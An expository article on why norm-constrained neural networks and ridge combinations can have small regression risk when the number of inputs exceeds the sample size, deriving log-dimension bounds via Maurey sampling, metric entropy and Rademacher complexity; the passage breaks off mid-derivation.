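# Why flexible neural-type estimators can have small risk when dimension exceeds sample size: convergence rates and the logarithm of the dimension

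## What is being estimated, and which dimension exceeds the sample size?

Regression uses a finite number of examples to estimate how the average value of an outcome depends on a set of inputs. Neural networks are among the most flexible tools for it. A network with one hidden layer computes many simple functions of the inputs and takes their weighted sum, and training adjusts the weights to fit the examples. Classical bounds on the error of such a fit are powers of d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n the number of examples, so they give no useful guarantee once d exceeds n. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks*, proved bounds that depend on the size of the weights and involve d only through its logarithm. Klusowski and Barron (2017), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*,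 proved lower limits on the error that any method can guarantee for the same kind of problem.

### The regression problem

The data consist of n independent pairs of an input X and an output Y. Each input is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1, so it is a point in the cube $[-1,1]^d$. The output is

$$Y = f(X) + \varepsilon ,$$

where the noise ε averages to zero at every input. The function f is the regression function: f(x) is the mean of Y among all cases whose input is x. If X holds a patient's laboratory results and Y is the blood pressure a month later, f(x) is the average later blood pressure of patients with results x.

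An estimator is any rule that turns the n pairs into a function $\hat f$. Its risk is $\mathbb E\|\hat f - f\|^2$, the squared difference between $\hat f$ and f at a new input, averaged over the random sample and the new input. The expected squared error of using $\hat f$ to predict a new output Y is the risk plus the variance of the noise, which no estimator can reduce.

Risk depends on the unknown f, so theorems usually concern the worst case over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions. The minimax risk $R_{n,d}(\mathcal F)$ is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can guarantee:

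$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\|\hat f - f\|^2 .$$

Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains only constant functions and the noise has variance σ². The average of the n outputs then has risk σ²/n whatever the true constant is, so the minimax risk is at most σ²/n. We can prove an upper bound like this with one good estimator, but proving a lower bound is harder because it must apply to every possible estimator.

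### Ridge combinations and the size of their weights

A ridge function applies a function φ of one variable to a linear combination of the inputs. Its graph looks like a corrugated sheet: the value changes in one direction and stays constant in all directions perpendicular to it. A ridge combination with m terms is

$$f_m(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k\, \phi(a_k \cdot x - b_k).$$

In the language of neural networks, each term is a hidden unit, φ is the activation function, the d entries of $a_k$ are the inner weights, $b_k$ is a shift and $c_k$ is an outer weight. If φ is a sigmoid (a smooth step) or a ramp, the model is a neural network with one hidden layer; if φ is a sine, it is a sinusoidal model. Fitting adjusts the inner weights, so the method in effect chooses its terms from an infinite dictionary of ridge functions, whereas a polynomial fit, for example, uses a list of terms fixed beforehand.

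Klusowski and Barron limit the sum of absolute inner weights at each hidden unit to at most $v_0$, the inner norm bound, and the sum of absolute outer weights to at most $v_1$, the outer norm bound. Summing absolute values is the natural choice on a cube because the maximum of $|a \cdot x|$ over $x \in [-1,1]^d$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $a$.

A small example with d = 4 shows how the numbers behave. Let φ be the clipped linear function, which equals z between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range, and take three units:

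$$f(x) = 2\,\phi(x_1 + x_2) - 1.5\,\phi(x_1 + x_2) + \phi(2x_3 - x_4).$$

The inner weights have absolute sums 2, 2 and 3, so $v_0$ must be at least 3. The outer weights have absolute sum 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5. But the first two units compute the same function and partly cancel, so merging them gives $0.5\,\phi(x_1 + x_2) + \phi(2x_3 - x_4)$, which has an outer sum of only 1.5. No other way of writing the function has a smaller outer sum, because the function reaches 1.5, for instance at x = (1, 1, 1, −1), and each unit can add at most the absolute value of its outer weight.

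That smallest possible outer sum, 1.5 here, is the variation norm of f with respect to the dictionary. Klusowski and Barron formally define the norm as the smallest limit of outer sums among ridge combinations that approach f, which also covers functions that no finite network represents exactly. The variation norm thus depends on f and the dictionary, not on the particular way of writing f that gave 4.5.

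If the example had 996 more inputs, all of which f ignores, the three-unit network would grow from 18 adjustable parameters to 3,006, but the values 3, 4.5 and 1.5 would not change. This is why Klusowski and Barron interpret $v_0$ and $v_1$ as effective dimensions. If a weight vector has bounded entries and only $v_0$ of them are non-negligible, their absolute values sum to about $v_0$, however many inputs there are.

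The class in their theorems, $\mathcal F_{v_0,v_1}$, contains every ridge combination that satisfies both limits, plus the functions that such combinations approach. The class does not restrict m, so a network of any width belongs to it if its weights are small enough in total.

### How large is a class of functions?

Estimation gets harder as the class of candidate functions gets richer, and the theory has several ways to express richness as a number.

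Metric entropy is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to come within a distance ε of every function in the class. If the class consists of the constant functions with values between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, five functions are needed (the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), so the metric entropy is log 5, about 1.6.

A packing is a set of functions in the class that are all at least a given distance from one another. For example, the ten constant functions 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1 form a packing at distance 0.1. Large packings lead to lower bounds on risk, because if we cannot tell from the data which member of the packing produced them, every estimator will sometimes be wrong by about half the spacing. The packing number and the covering number are closely related, and Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, call the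 logarithm of either one "metric entropy".

They also showed how entropy fixes the rate. For regression with Gaussian noise over a sufficiently rich class of bounded functions, the minimax risk is of the order $\varepsilon_n^2$, where $\varepsilon_n$ solves

$$\varepsilon_n^2 = \frac{M(\varepsilon_n)}{n}$$

and M(ε) is the metric entropy at distance ε. Suppose M(ε) = A/ε² for some number A. Then $\varepsilon_n^4 = A/n$, and the risk is of the order $(A/n)^{1/2}$. The fractional powers in this subject come from equations of this kind. The dimension sits inside A, and everything turns on whether A grows like d or like log d.

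Rademacher complexity approaches richness from another side. Attach a random sign σ, plus or minus one, to each of the n inputs, and let the class choose the function that correlates best with the signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_\sigma \Big[ \sup_{h \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i) \Big].$$

With n = 2 and a class containing only the constants 1 and −1, the best correlation with the random signs is 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ, so the average is 1/2. The average falls to about 0.08 at n = 100, because a constant usually correlates only weakly with 100 random signs. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1 at any sample size. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels. They found that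 many fitted the labels perfectly, and inferred that the complexity of these unrestricted networks is near 1. Limiting the weights can lower the complexity.

### Inputs, parameters and examples

The input dimension d (the number of coordinates of each input) and the parameter count p (the number of adjustable weights) can each exceed the sample size n. Discussions of neural networks often conflate the two. A model is overparameterised when p is greater than n.

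Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. After cropping, each photograph had 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so d = 2,352. The network had 1,209,866 weights, nearly all of them inner weights (2,352 × 512 = 1,204,224). The table gives the weight count for the same design on three other kinds of data. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, which Zhang and colleagues resized to 299 × 299 pixels. The last row uses round numbers for a gene-expression study that measures the activity of 7,000 genes in 70 patients and predicts a single outcome.

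| Data | Examples n | Inputs d | Weights p (512 hidden units) | d/n | p/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 407,050 | 0.013 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 2,352 | 1,209,866 | 0.047 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 268,203 | 137,833,448 | 0.21 | 108 |
| Gene expression (round numbers) | 70 | 7,000 | 3,585,025 | 100 | 51,000 |

In every row, the network has more weights than there are examples, but only the last row has more inputs than examples. The image benchmarks are classification tasks, where the output is a category, but this doesn't affect the comparison of sizes.

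In a fully connected network each hidden unit has d inner weights, so d > n implies p > n even with a single hidden unit. The converse is false, since networks trained on all three image benchmarks have p > n although d < n. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence about overparameterised models, but hardly any evidence about learning with more input variables than examples.

The puzzle about parameters is the older of the two. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Breiman raised it in 1995 and Bartlett in 1998, long before deep learning became popular. Bartlett also gave a bound that depends on the absolute sums of the weights at each unit but not on the number of units. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), Huang, Rosasco and colleagues note that existing guarantees for functions built up from simpler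 ones still require fewer parameters than examples, and they use the norm of the weights to avoid this restriction.

Barron and Klusowski (2018), in *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks*, distinguish the two situations. They first describe networks that generalise well despite "far more parameters than observations", then call the phenomenon particularly striking when the input dimension is far greater than the sample size. They name molecular biology, medical imaging and astrophysics as examples of the second case, but give no specific data sets or their sizes.

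### The puzzle as Klusowski and Barron stated it

The classical bound comes from a trade-off in the number of units. A target in $\mathcal F_{v_0,v_1}$ has an approximation by m units with squared error at most $v_1^2/m$, so more units help. But each unit has d inner weights to pin down from the data, at a total cost of order $m\,d \log n / n$. Choosing the best m gives

$$\inf_m \Big\{ \frac{v_1^2}{m} + \frac{c\,m\,d \log n}{n} \Big\} = 2 v_1 \Big( \frac{c\, d \log n}{n} \Big)^{1/2},$$

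where the constant c depends on the noise and the activation function.

If the activation function takes values between −1 and 1, $|f|$ never exceeds $v_1$. An estimator that always answers zero therefore has risk at most $v_1^2$, and any bound above that level is vacuous. If we set $v_1$ and the constants to 1 and drop the logarithm, $(d/n)^{1/2}$ is 10 in the gene-expression row, ten times the maximum risk of answering zero. On ImageNet, where d is smaller than n, it is 0.46, still nearly half that maximum. Klusowski and Barron accordingly describe the classical bounds as useful only when the sample size is much larger than the dimension.

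However, Klusowski and Barron write in their 2017 paper that flexible, network-like models have often performed well in practice "in situations in which d is of much larger order than n". If so, the classical bounds do not account for something that helps these models succeed.

The support they offer for the observation is thin. Both their 2016 and 2017 papers cite only a review, *Deep learning* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), which surveys the field's methods and successes but does not compare input dimension with sample size. It describes a typical system as having hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled examples, and its best-known success, ImageNet, has d < n in the table. The review also mentions drug molecules and mutations in DNA, where inputs may well outnumber examples, but it gives no sizes. LeCun and colleagues report that preliminary training on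 unlabelled data helps to prevent overfitting on small data sets, which suggests that plain training struggled there. The theorems do not depend on experience with real data, but the empirical half of the puzzle needs its own evidence from measurements on data with d > n.

### The form of the rate

The bounds that Klusowski and Barron put in place of the classical ones have the form

$$R_{n,d}(\mathcal F_{v_0,v_1}) \le C \Big( \frac{v_0^2\, v_1^4 \log(d+1)}{n} \Big)^{\gamma}$$

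for a fixed positive rate exponent γ and a constant C. With the norms held fixed, the bound goes to zero whenever log d grows more slowly than n, so the number of inputs may be almost exponential in the number of examples. The parameter count does not appear at all. How a limit on the weights turns d into log d is a matter of counting ridge functions more cleverly.

Logarithms of a dimension were already familiar from linear regression with many candidate variables, most of them irrelevant. Klusowski and Barron stress that the logarithm in that problem is of the dictionary's size, the number of candidate terms, whereas their own dictionary of ridge functions is infinite and d is only the number of coordinates that go into each term.

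The value of such a rate depends partly on whether it is sharp, or whether another estimator or a better proof could give a larger γ or a milder dependence on the norms. With d = 7,000 as before, $v_0$, $v_1$ and C set to 1, and a target risk of 0.1, the classical rate $(d/n)^{1/2}$ requires 700,000 examples. The logarithmic bound with γ = 1/3, one of the values Klusowski and Barron obtained, requires about 8,900, which is still more than d. With γ = 1/2 it requires about 890, so only in this last case does the bound guarantee the target risk with n smaller than d.

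The other question is whether the rate explains the performance of real networks. With the 70 patients of the table and γ = 1/3, the bound is 0.50 when $v_0 = 1$, half the risk of always predicting zero. When $v_0 = 3$, as in the three-unit example, the bound is 1.04, which is vacuous. The rate can therefore explain good performance only for target functions whose norms stay small as d grows. The explanation also requires a training method that finds a fit with small norms, but the estimator in the theorem minimises a penalised squared error over all ridge combinations, a problem that Klusowski and Barron call highly non-convex.

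## How does a limit on the weights replace the dimension by its logarithm?

The classical bounds grow with d because they use a list of candidate hidden units that varies each of the d inner weights separately, and this list becomes enormous. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most $v_0$, a far shorter list is enough. Klusowski and Barron construct it with a sampling argument from geometry called Maurey's empirical method.

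### The cost of the usual cover

A hidden unit computes φ(θ·x), where θ is its list of inner weights. (A shift counts as the weight of one extra input that always equals 1.) If the slope of φ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the outputs of two units at any input differ by no more than their values of θ·x do, so we only need to cover the linear functions θ·x.

The usual method covers the set of weight vectors with a fine net. Vershynin (2025) bounds the size of such a net in *High-Dimensional Probability* by comparing volumes. A ball of radius ε in d dimensions has $\varepsilon^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the large ball takes at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ small ones, and $(3/\varepsilon)^d$ are enough. The same comparison works if we use sums of absolute values to measure both the size of weight vectors and the distance between them. The metric entropy then lies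 between $d \log(v_0/\varepsilon)$ and $d \log(3v_0/\varepsilon)$, so it is proportional to d.

Such a net controls the error uniformly over inputs, because on the cube the absolute-sum distance between two weight vectors equals the largest difference between their linear functions at any input. Any net with this property has entropy at least $d\log(v_0/\varepsilon)$. Risk is an average over inputs, so a risk bound only requires the functions to be close on average, and a smaller net is enough for that.

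### Drawing inputs at random

Let θ be a weight vector whose entries have absolute values that sum to $v_0$. Divided by $v_0$, these absolute values sum to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Let V be a random vector with one nonzero entry. With probability $|\theta_j|/v_0$, that entry is the j-th, and it equals $v_0$ or $-v_0$, with the same sign as $\theta_j$. There are 2d vectors of this form. If the absolute values sum to less than $v_0$, V is the zero vector with the remaining probability. In both cases, the mean of V is θ.

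Now draw k independent copies of V and call their average $\bar\theta$. At any input x in the cube, V·x is one coordinate of x multiplied by $v_0$ or $-v_0$, so its absolute value is at most $v_0$ and its variance at most $v_0^2$. Averaging k independent draws divides the variance by k:

$$\mathbb E\,(\bar\theta\cdot x - \theta\cdot x)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V\cdot x)}{k} \le \frac{v_0^2}{k}.$$

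The dimension no longer appears, for the same reason that the precision of an opinion poll depends on the number of people polled and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Suppose $v_0 = 1$ and θ has the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 on the first, second and fourth inputs and zero elsewhere. Ten draws might pick the first input six times, the second three times and the fourth once. Averaging these draws gives the weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. Where the three inputs all equal 1, both weight vectors give 0.4. Where they equal 1, −1 and −1, the original gives 0.6 and the average gives 0.8, so the squared error is 0.04. The bound on its mean is 1/10.

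Because the bound holds at every input, it also holds for the mean squared error over any n inputs. Since a random average satisfies this bound in expectation, at least one of its possible values must satisfy it too. So for every θ, some average of k signed coordinate vectors approximates θ with mean squared error at most $v_0^2/k$ on the data. The count only requires that such an average exists, so we don't need to know which one it is.

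The argument works even when every input matters. If θ has the weight $v_0/d$ on every input, θ·x is $v_0$ times the mean of the coordinates, and using the mean of 100 randomly chosen coordinates instead gives a squared error of $v_0^2/100$. Equal weights are close to the worst case. Vershynin sets an exercise to show that the error bound is nearly tight, and this vector is an example: with $v_0 = 1$, any weighted average of k coordinate vectors (with non-negative weights that sum to 1) is at a squared Euclidean distance of at least 1/k − 1/d from it. If the input coordinates are independent random signs, that squared distance is the mean squared error. *Localized Gaussian width of M-convex hulls* (2017) describes the argument as a standard way to replace a weight vector by a sparse one with an error of the same order, and applies a refined version to the Lasso, which is linear regression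 with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights.

### Counting the averages

For an error of ε we need $k = (v_0/\varepsilon)^2$ draws, and the remaining task is to count the possible averages. The order of the draws makes no difference, so Klusowski and Barron count the ways to distribute k draws among 2d + 1 vectors (the signed coordinate vectors and zero). The number is $\binom{2d+k}{k}$, and its logarithm is at most $2k\log(d+1)$. A simpler count in *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps* (2018) treats every sequence of draws as different and gives $(2d+1)^k$. With either count, the metric entropy is at most of the order

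$$\Big(\frac{v_0}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2 \log(d+1).$$

The table compares this with the usual cover for $v_0 = 1$ and ε = 0.1, which means k = 100 draws. The table leaves out the constant factor 2.

| Inputs d | log(d+1) | Sampling cover, $(v_0/\varepsilon)^2\log(d+1)$ | Usual cover, $d\log(3v_0/\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 691 | 3,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,382 | 3.4 million |
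| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 2,072 | 3.4 billion |

Going from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies the entropy of the usual cover by a thousand but only doubles the logarithm, because a million is a thousand squared. For a million inputs, the logarithm of the exact count $\binom{2{,}000{,}100}{100}$ is 1,087, so the rounded formula is not far off.

Vershynin shows that metric entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is essentially the number of bits needed to specify a member of the class to within ε. For a million inputs, one of the sampled averages takes about 1,570 bits (less than 200 bytes), while a point of the usual net takes about 600 kilobytes.

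The 200 bytes encode a list of 100 draws, each consisting of an input and a sign. There are 2d possible pairs, so each draw adds log(2d) to the description length. The logarithm in the bound is therefore the information needed to specify one input and its sign, and $(v_0/\varepsilon)^2$ is the number of draws. The sizes of the weights don't have to be recorded separately, because an input with a large weight appears in the list more often. The usual net records a value for each of the million inputs, including those whose weight is zero.

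The sampling formula gives a smaller value than the usual one only at moderate accuracy. The factor $(v_0/\varepsilon)^2$ grows much faster than a logarithm as ε shrinks, and once ε is near $v_0/\sqrt d$ the two formulas give similar values. With a million inputs and ε = 0.001, the sampling formula gives 13.8 million and the usual one 8.0 million. Klusowski and Barron therefore still use the usual kind of cover for problems where d is small compared with n.

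### From one hidden unit to a whole network

The outer weights of a ridge combination allow the same treatment. Klusowski and Barron sample twice. They draw $m_1$ hidden units with probabilities proportional to the absolute outer weights, then replace the inner weights of each drawn unit by an average of $m_0$ signed coordinate vectors. For a function with variation norm v and an activation function with slope at most 1, some network of this form has a squared error of at most

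$$\frac{v^2}{m_1} + \frac{v^2 v_0^2}{m_0}.$$

The number of such networks is at most of the order $d^{\,m_0 m_1}$, so the entropy is roughly $m_0 m_1 \log d$.

Suppose $v$ and $v_0$ are 1, $d$ is a million, and both sample sizes are 100. The squared error is then at most 0.02, and the entropy is about 138,000. The original network may have any number of hidden units. With 1,000 of them, it would have more than a billion weights, but the entropy would still be about 138,000.

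If the slope of φ also changes at a limited rate, the random errors in θ·x cancel to first order when we average over the draws, and the second error term falls as $1/m_0^2$. Smoother activation functions therefore need fewer inner draws, which gives them better risk exponents. Barron and Klusowski later extended the sampling to networks with many layers.

### The largest of many random sums

We can also get the logarithm without counting, by bounding the Rademacher complexity directly. *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2018) gives a short proof for networks with ramp-type activation functions. Let $\sigma_i$ be a random sign assigned to the i-th input. The Rademacher complexity measures how well a network with norm bounds $v_0$ and $v_1$ can match these signs.

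The correlation of a network with the signs is a weighted sum of the correlations of its hidden units. Since the absolute outer weights sum to at most $v_1$, the total is at most $v_1$ times the largest absolute correlation a single unit can have, regardless of the number of hidden units.

Next we remove the activation function. By the contraction principle, applying a function with slope at most 1 to the values θ·x cannot increase their best correlation with the signs, averaged over the signs. This step introduces a factor of 2 because the previous step used absolute values.

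What remains is a linear function, and its correlation with the signs is θ multiplied by the vector $\frac1n\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$. With a budget of $v_0$ for the absolute weights, the best choice is to spend everything on the coordinate where this vector has its largest entry:

$$\sup_{\|\theta\|_1 \le v_0} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, \theta\cdot x_i = \frac{v_0}{n} \max_{j \le d} \Big|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i x_{ij}\Big| .$$

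Here $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $x_{ij}$ is the j-th coordinate of the i-th input. Each of the d sums adds n numbers between −1 and 1 with random signs, so its typical size is at most about $\sqrt n$. The probability that it exceeds $t\sqrt n$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. Counting each sum with both signs gives 2d candidates, and the expected number above $t\sqrt n$ is at most $2d\,e^{-t^2/2}$, which reaches 1 at $t = \sqrt{2\log(2d)}$. The largest sum is therefore about $\sqrt{2n\log(2d)}$ at most, and this is also a valid bound on its mean. Putting the steps together gives

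$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n \le 2\,v_0 v_1 \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d)}{n}} .$$

E and colleagues state the bound with the path norm in place of $v_0v_1$. To compute the path norm, multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output, take the absolute value of each product, and add the results. The path norm never exceeds $v_0v_1$. They credit the result to Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, whose more general bound for any number of layers appears in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017).

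In this derivation, the logarithm comes from chance matches between the inputs and the noise. Among a million inputs unrelated to the outcome, a few will match the noise in the sample closely, and the best match improves as $\sqrt{\log d}$. With both norm bounds equal to 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity bound is 0.078 for a thousand inputs and 0.108 for a million. For the gene-expression study with 7,000 genes and 70 patients, it is 1.04, which is uninformative because a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 always has complexity at most 1. Extra inputs raise the bound only slightly, but n must still be well above log d for the bound to be useful.

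Both derivations use the fact that the set of allowed weight vectors has only 2d corners. In the sampling argument, any allowed weight vector is an average of corners. In the other, the best match to the random signs always lies at a corner.

### Why Euclidean bounds have no logarithm

Many bounds for neural networks measure weights and inputs by their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) starts with the best-known case, a linear function. If its weight vector has length at most $M$ and every input has length at most $B$, the error from having only $n$ examples is of the order $MB/\sqrt n$, which does not contain the dimension or its logarithm.

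In the last steps of the previous argument, a weight vector of length M now matches the signs best when it points in the direction of $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$, and the correlation is M/n times the length of that sum. The mean of its squared length is the sum of the squared input lengths, because the signs are independent and the products of different inputs cancel. This is at most $nB^2$, so the complexity is at most $MB/\sqrt n$. The argument never takes the largest of d sums, so the bound has no logarithm of d. Golowich and colleagues also consider a limit on the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, with each input coordinate bounded, and that bound does include the logarithm of the input dimension.

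The Euclidean bound assumes more about the data, although it looks better. A point of the cube whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 has length $\sqrt d$. If the coordinates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the length is still about $\sqrt{d/3}$. In the worst case B is $\sqrt d$ and the bound becomes $M\sqrt{d/n}$, which again depends on a power of d/n.

Which bound is smaller depends on the weights. Consider linear functions of a million inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and 10,000 examples. If a single input has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the absolute sum and the Euclidean length are both 1. The absolute-sum bound $\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ is then 0.054, while the Euclidean bound is 10. If the same total weight is spread evenly over all inputs, the absolute sum is still 1, but the length falls to 0.001 and the Euclidean bound to 0.01. For weight vectors with equal non-zero entries, the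 two bounds cross at about 34,000 active inputs. The absolute-sum bound is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\log(2d)}$ times the Euclidean bound, here 5.4 times, and it is 186 times smaller when only one input has non-zero weight.

The shapes of the two sets explain the difference. The set of vectors with absolute sum at most 1 and the Euclidean ball of vectors with length at most 1 both reach a distance of 1 from the origin. But the absolute-sum set reaches that far only at its 2d corners, and a theorem in Vershynin implies that for a million inputs it has no more volume than a Euclidean ball of radius 0.011. Vershynin also compares how far each set extends, on average, along a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This average grows as $\sqrt{\log d}$ for the absolute-sum set and as $\sqrt d$ for the Euclidean ball.

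Rescaling every input to length 1 makes B equal to 1, but a typical coordinate then has size $1/\sqrt d$. A function that depends noticeably on one coordinate therefore needs a weight of order $\sqrt d$, so M grows with the dimension instead of B. The Euclidean bound is free of the dimension only when the inputs are short without rescaling. For example, if each input records which words of a large vocabulary occur in a document, the input for a document with 100 different words has length 10, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

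## Which exponents have been proved, and where does each come from?

A finite list of functions leads to a risk bound through a simple estimator, which picks the function with the smallest mean squared residual on the data. A residual is the observed output minus the fitted value. This estimator can err because the nearest function on the list may still be a distance ε from the true one, and because noise may make a worse function fit better.

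To see how much the noise matters, let $\xi_i$ be the noise in the i-th observation, Gaussian with variance σ², and suppose that the true function f is on the list. Another function g, whose mean squared difference from f at the n inputs is D², fits the data better than f only if

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big) > D^2 .$$

The left side is a normal variable with mean zero and variance $4\sigma^2D^2/n$, so this happens with probability at most $e^{-nD^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. In a list of N functions, the expected number that are at least this far from f and still fit better is at most N times that probability, which drops below 1 once D² exceeds $8\sigma^2\log N/n$. The noise therefore adds an error of order log N/n. Since log N is the metric entropy M(ε) of the class when the list is as short as possible, the total risk is of the order

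$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{M(\varepsilon)}{n}.$$

A finer list reduces the first term and increases the second, and the two are equal at the ε that solves Yang and Barron's equation. If $M(\varepsilon) = A\,\varepsilon^{-a}$, the risk is then of the order

$$\Big(\frac{A}{n}\Big)^{2/(2+a)} .$$

This balancing rule turns every bound on metric entropy into a rate exponent, which depends on how quickly the list grows as we ask for more accuracy. The exponent is 1/3 when a = 4, 2/5 when a = 3, and 1/2 when a = 2.

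### What the inner weights add to the list

With both norms equal to 1, drawing $m_1$ hidden units and $m_0$ inputs for each unit gives a squared error of at most $1/m_1 + 1/m_0$ and an entropy of about $m_0m_1\log d$. To make this error bound of order $\varepsilon^2$, both $m_1$ and $m_0$ must be of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the entropy grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}\log d$. The balancing rule then gives the exponent 1/3.

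A smoother activation function shortens the list. Suppose that the slope of φ changes at a rate of at most 1, and let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the $m_0$ draws that replaces the inner weight vector θ. To second order,

$$\phi(\bar\theta\cdot x) \approx \phi(\theta\cdot x) + \phi'(\theta\cdot x)\,(\bar\theta-\theta)\cdot x + \tfrac12\,\phi''(\theta\cdot x)\,\big((\bar\theta-\theta)\cdot x\big)^2 .$$

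Averaged over the draws, the middle term is zero because $\bar\theta$ has mean θ, and the last term is at most $1/(2m_0)$. The bias of a hidden unit (its average error over the draws) is therefore of order $1/m_0$ if the activation function φ is smooth, but can be as large as $1/\sqrt{m_0}$ if φ has a kink.

For example, take an input at which θ·x = 0 and each draw contributes 1 or −1 with equal probability. The ramp function max(z, 0), also called ReLU, should give 0. Applied to the average of 100 draws, it gives 0.040 on average, and with 10,000 draws it gives 0.0040. For the smoother function $\tfrac12\max(z,0)^2$, the corresponding values are 0.0025 and 0.000025. A hundred times as many draws therefore reduce the bias of the ramp by a factor of 10 and the bias of the squared ramp by a factor of 100. Klusowski and Barron (2016) proved in *Approximation by Combinations of ReLU and Squared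 ReLU Ridge Functions* that with the squared ramp, the approximation error is inversely proportional to the number of non-zero inner weights per unit.

The random part of a unit's error matters less because it averages out over the $m_1$ units, as does the error from drawing the units. For a smooth activation function, the squared error of the whole network is therefore of order $1/m_1 + 1/m_0^2$. Since $m_0$ then only has to be of order $1/\varepsilon$, the entropy grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}\log d$ and the exponent rises to 2/5.

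### Where noise lowers the exponent

These two exponents hold for an estimator that searches only the list, where every inner weight is a multiple of $v_0/m_0$. Klusowski and Barron also analysed an estimator that may use any weights. It minimises the mean squared residual plus a penalty that grows with the total outer weight, so it can be used without knowing the target's norm in advance. Their proof still uses the list, replacing the fitted function $\hat f$ with a nearby list member and accounting for the change in fit. With noisy data, this replacement loosens the risk bound considerably.

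Let $\bar f$ be the average, over all possible draws, of the sampled network that replaces $\hat f$. Drawing hidden units causes no bias, because on average the drawn units reproduce the original weighted sum. They only add a variance of order $1/m_1$ to the squared residuals. The bias $\bar f - \hat f$ comes entirely from the inner draws, and it changes the squared residual at an observation (x, Y) to

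$$(Y-\bar f)^2 = (Y-\hat f)^2 + 2\,(Y-\hat f)(\hat f-\bar f) + (\hat f-\bar f)^2 .$$

The middle term is linear in the bias. Even when the fit is good, the residual $Y-\hat f$ is about as large as the noise, and because $\hat f$ depends on the noise, we cannot assume that positive and negative contributions cancel. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the bias is 0.1, the middle term can contribute 0.2, while the squared term contributes only 0.01.

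Without noise, $Y-\hat f$ is the estimation error. Since 2ab is at most a² + b², the middle term is then at most the squared estimation error plus the squared bias, which changes the bound by a constant factor but not the exponent. For the discretised search, the proof avoids the linear term by comparing the estimate with the list member closest to f. That member does not depend on the noise, so the corresponding middle term averages to zero.

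With both norms equal to 1, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac1{m_1} + b(m_0) + \frac{m_0m_1\log d}{n},$$

where $b(m_0)$ is the term from the inner draws. The table gives this term and the resulting exponent. The third column gives the value of $m_0$ that brings $b(m_0)$ down to 0.01.

| Setting | $b(m_0)$ | Draws per unit | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy data, search over all weights, φ with limited slope | $1/\sqrt{m_0}$ | 10,000 | 1/4 |
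| Noisy data, search over all weights, smoother φ | $1/m_0$ | 100 | 1/3 |
| No noise or a discretised search, φ with limited slope | $1/m_0$ | 100 | 1/3 |
| Discretised search, smoother φ | $1/m_0^2$ | 10 | 2/5 |

We can check the top row by making all three terms the size of the final risk $r$. This happens when $m_1 = 1/r$, $m_0 = 1/r^2$ and $r^{-3}\log d/n = r$, so $r = (\log d/n)^{1/4}$. The other rows work the same way.

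The discretised search has better exponents but is no easier to carry out. For a million inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 draws per unit, the list contains about $10^{6000}$ networks. Klusowski and Barron also analysed a greedy version of their estimator, which builds the network one unit at a time.

The published versions of their paper emphasise different rows of this table. The July 2016 abstract gives the exponent 1/4 for ramp, sinusoidal, sigmoidal and other bounded activation functions with limited slope. The abstract of the final version, from October 2018, gives 1/3 instead and adds 2/5 for the discretised search. One sentence in the final version extends the exponent 2/5 to every activation function with limited slope, but the paper's own table of results gives it only for the smoother ones. The paper's entropy bounds support its table, since they grow as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for a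 general activation function with limited slope and as $\varepsilon^{-3}$ only for a smoother one.

### An exponent of 1/2

For a penalised fit over all weights, the linear term came from a worst case in which the noise is perfectly aligned with the bias. Rademacher complexity averages over random signs instead, and using it removes the loss caused by assuming the worst case.

Suppose $\hat f$ minimises the mean squared residual over all of $\mathcal F_{v_0,v_1}$, which contains f. Then $\hat f$ fits the data at least as well as f does, and expanding the squares gives

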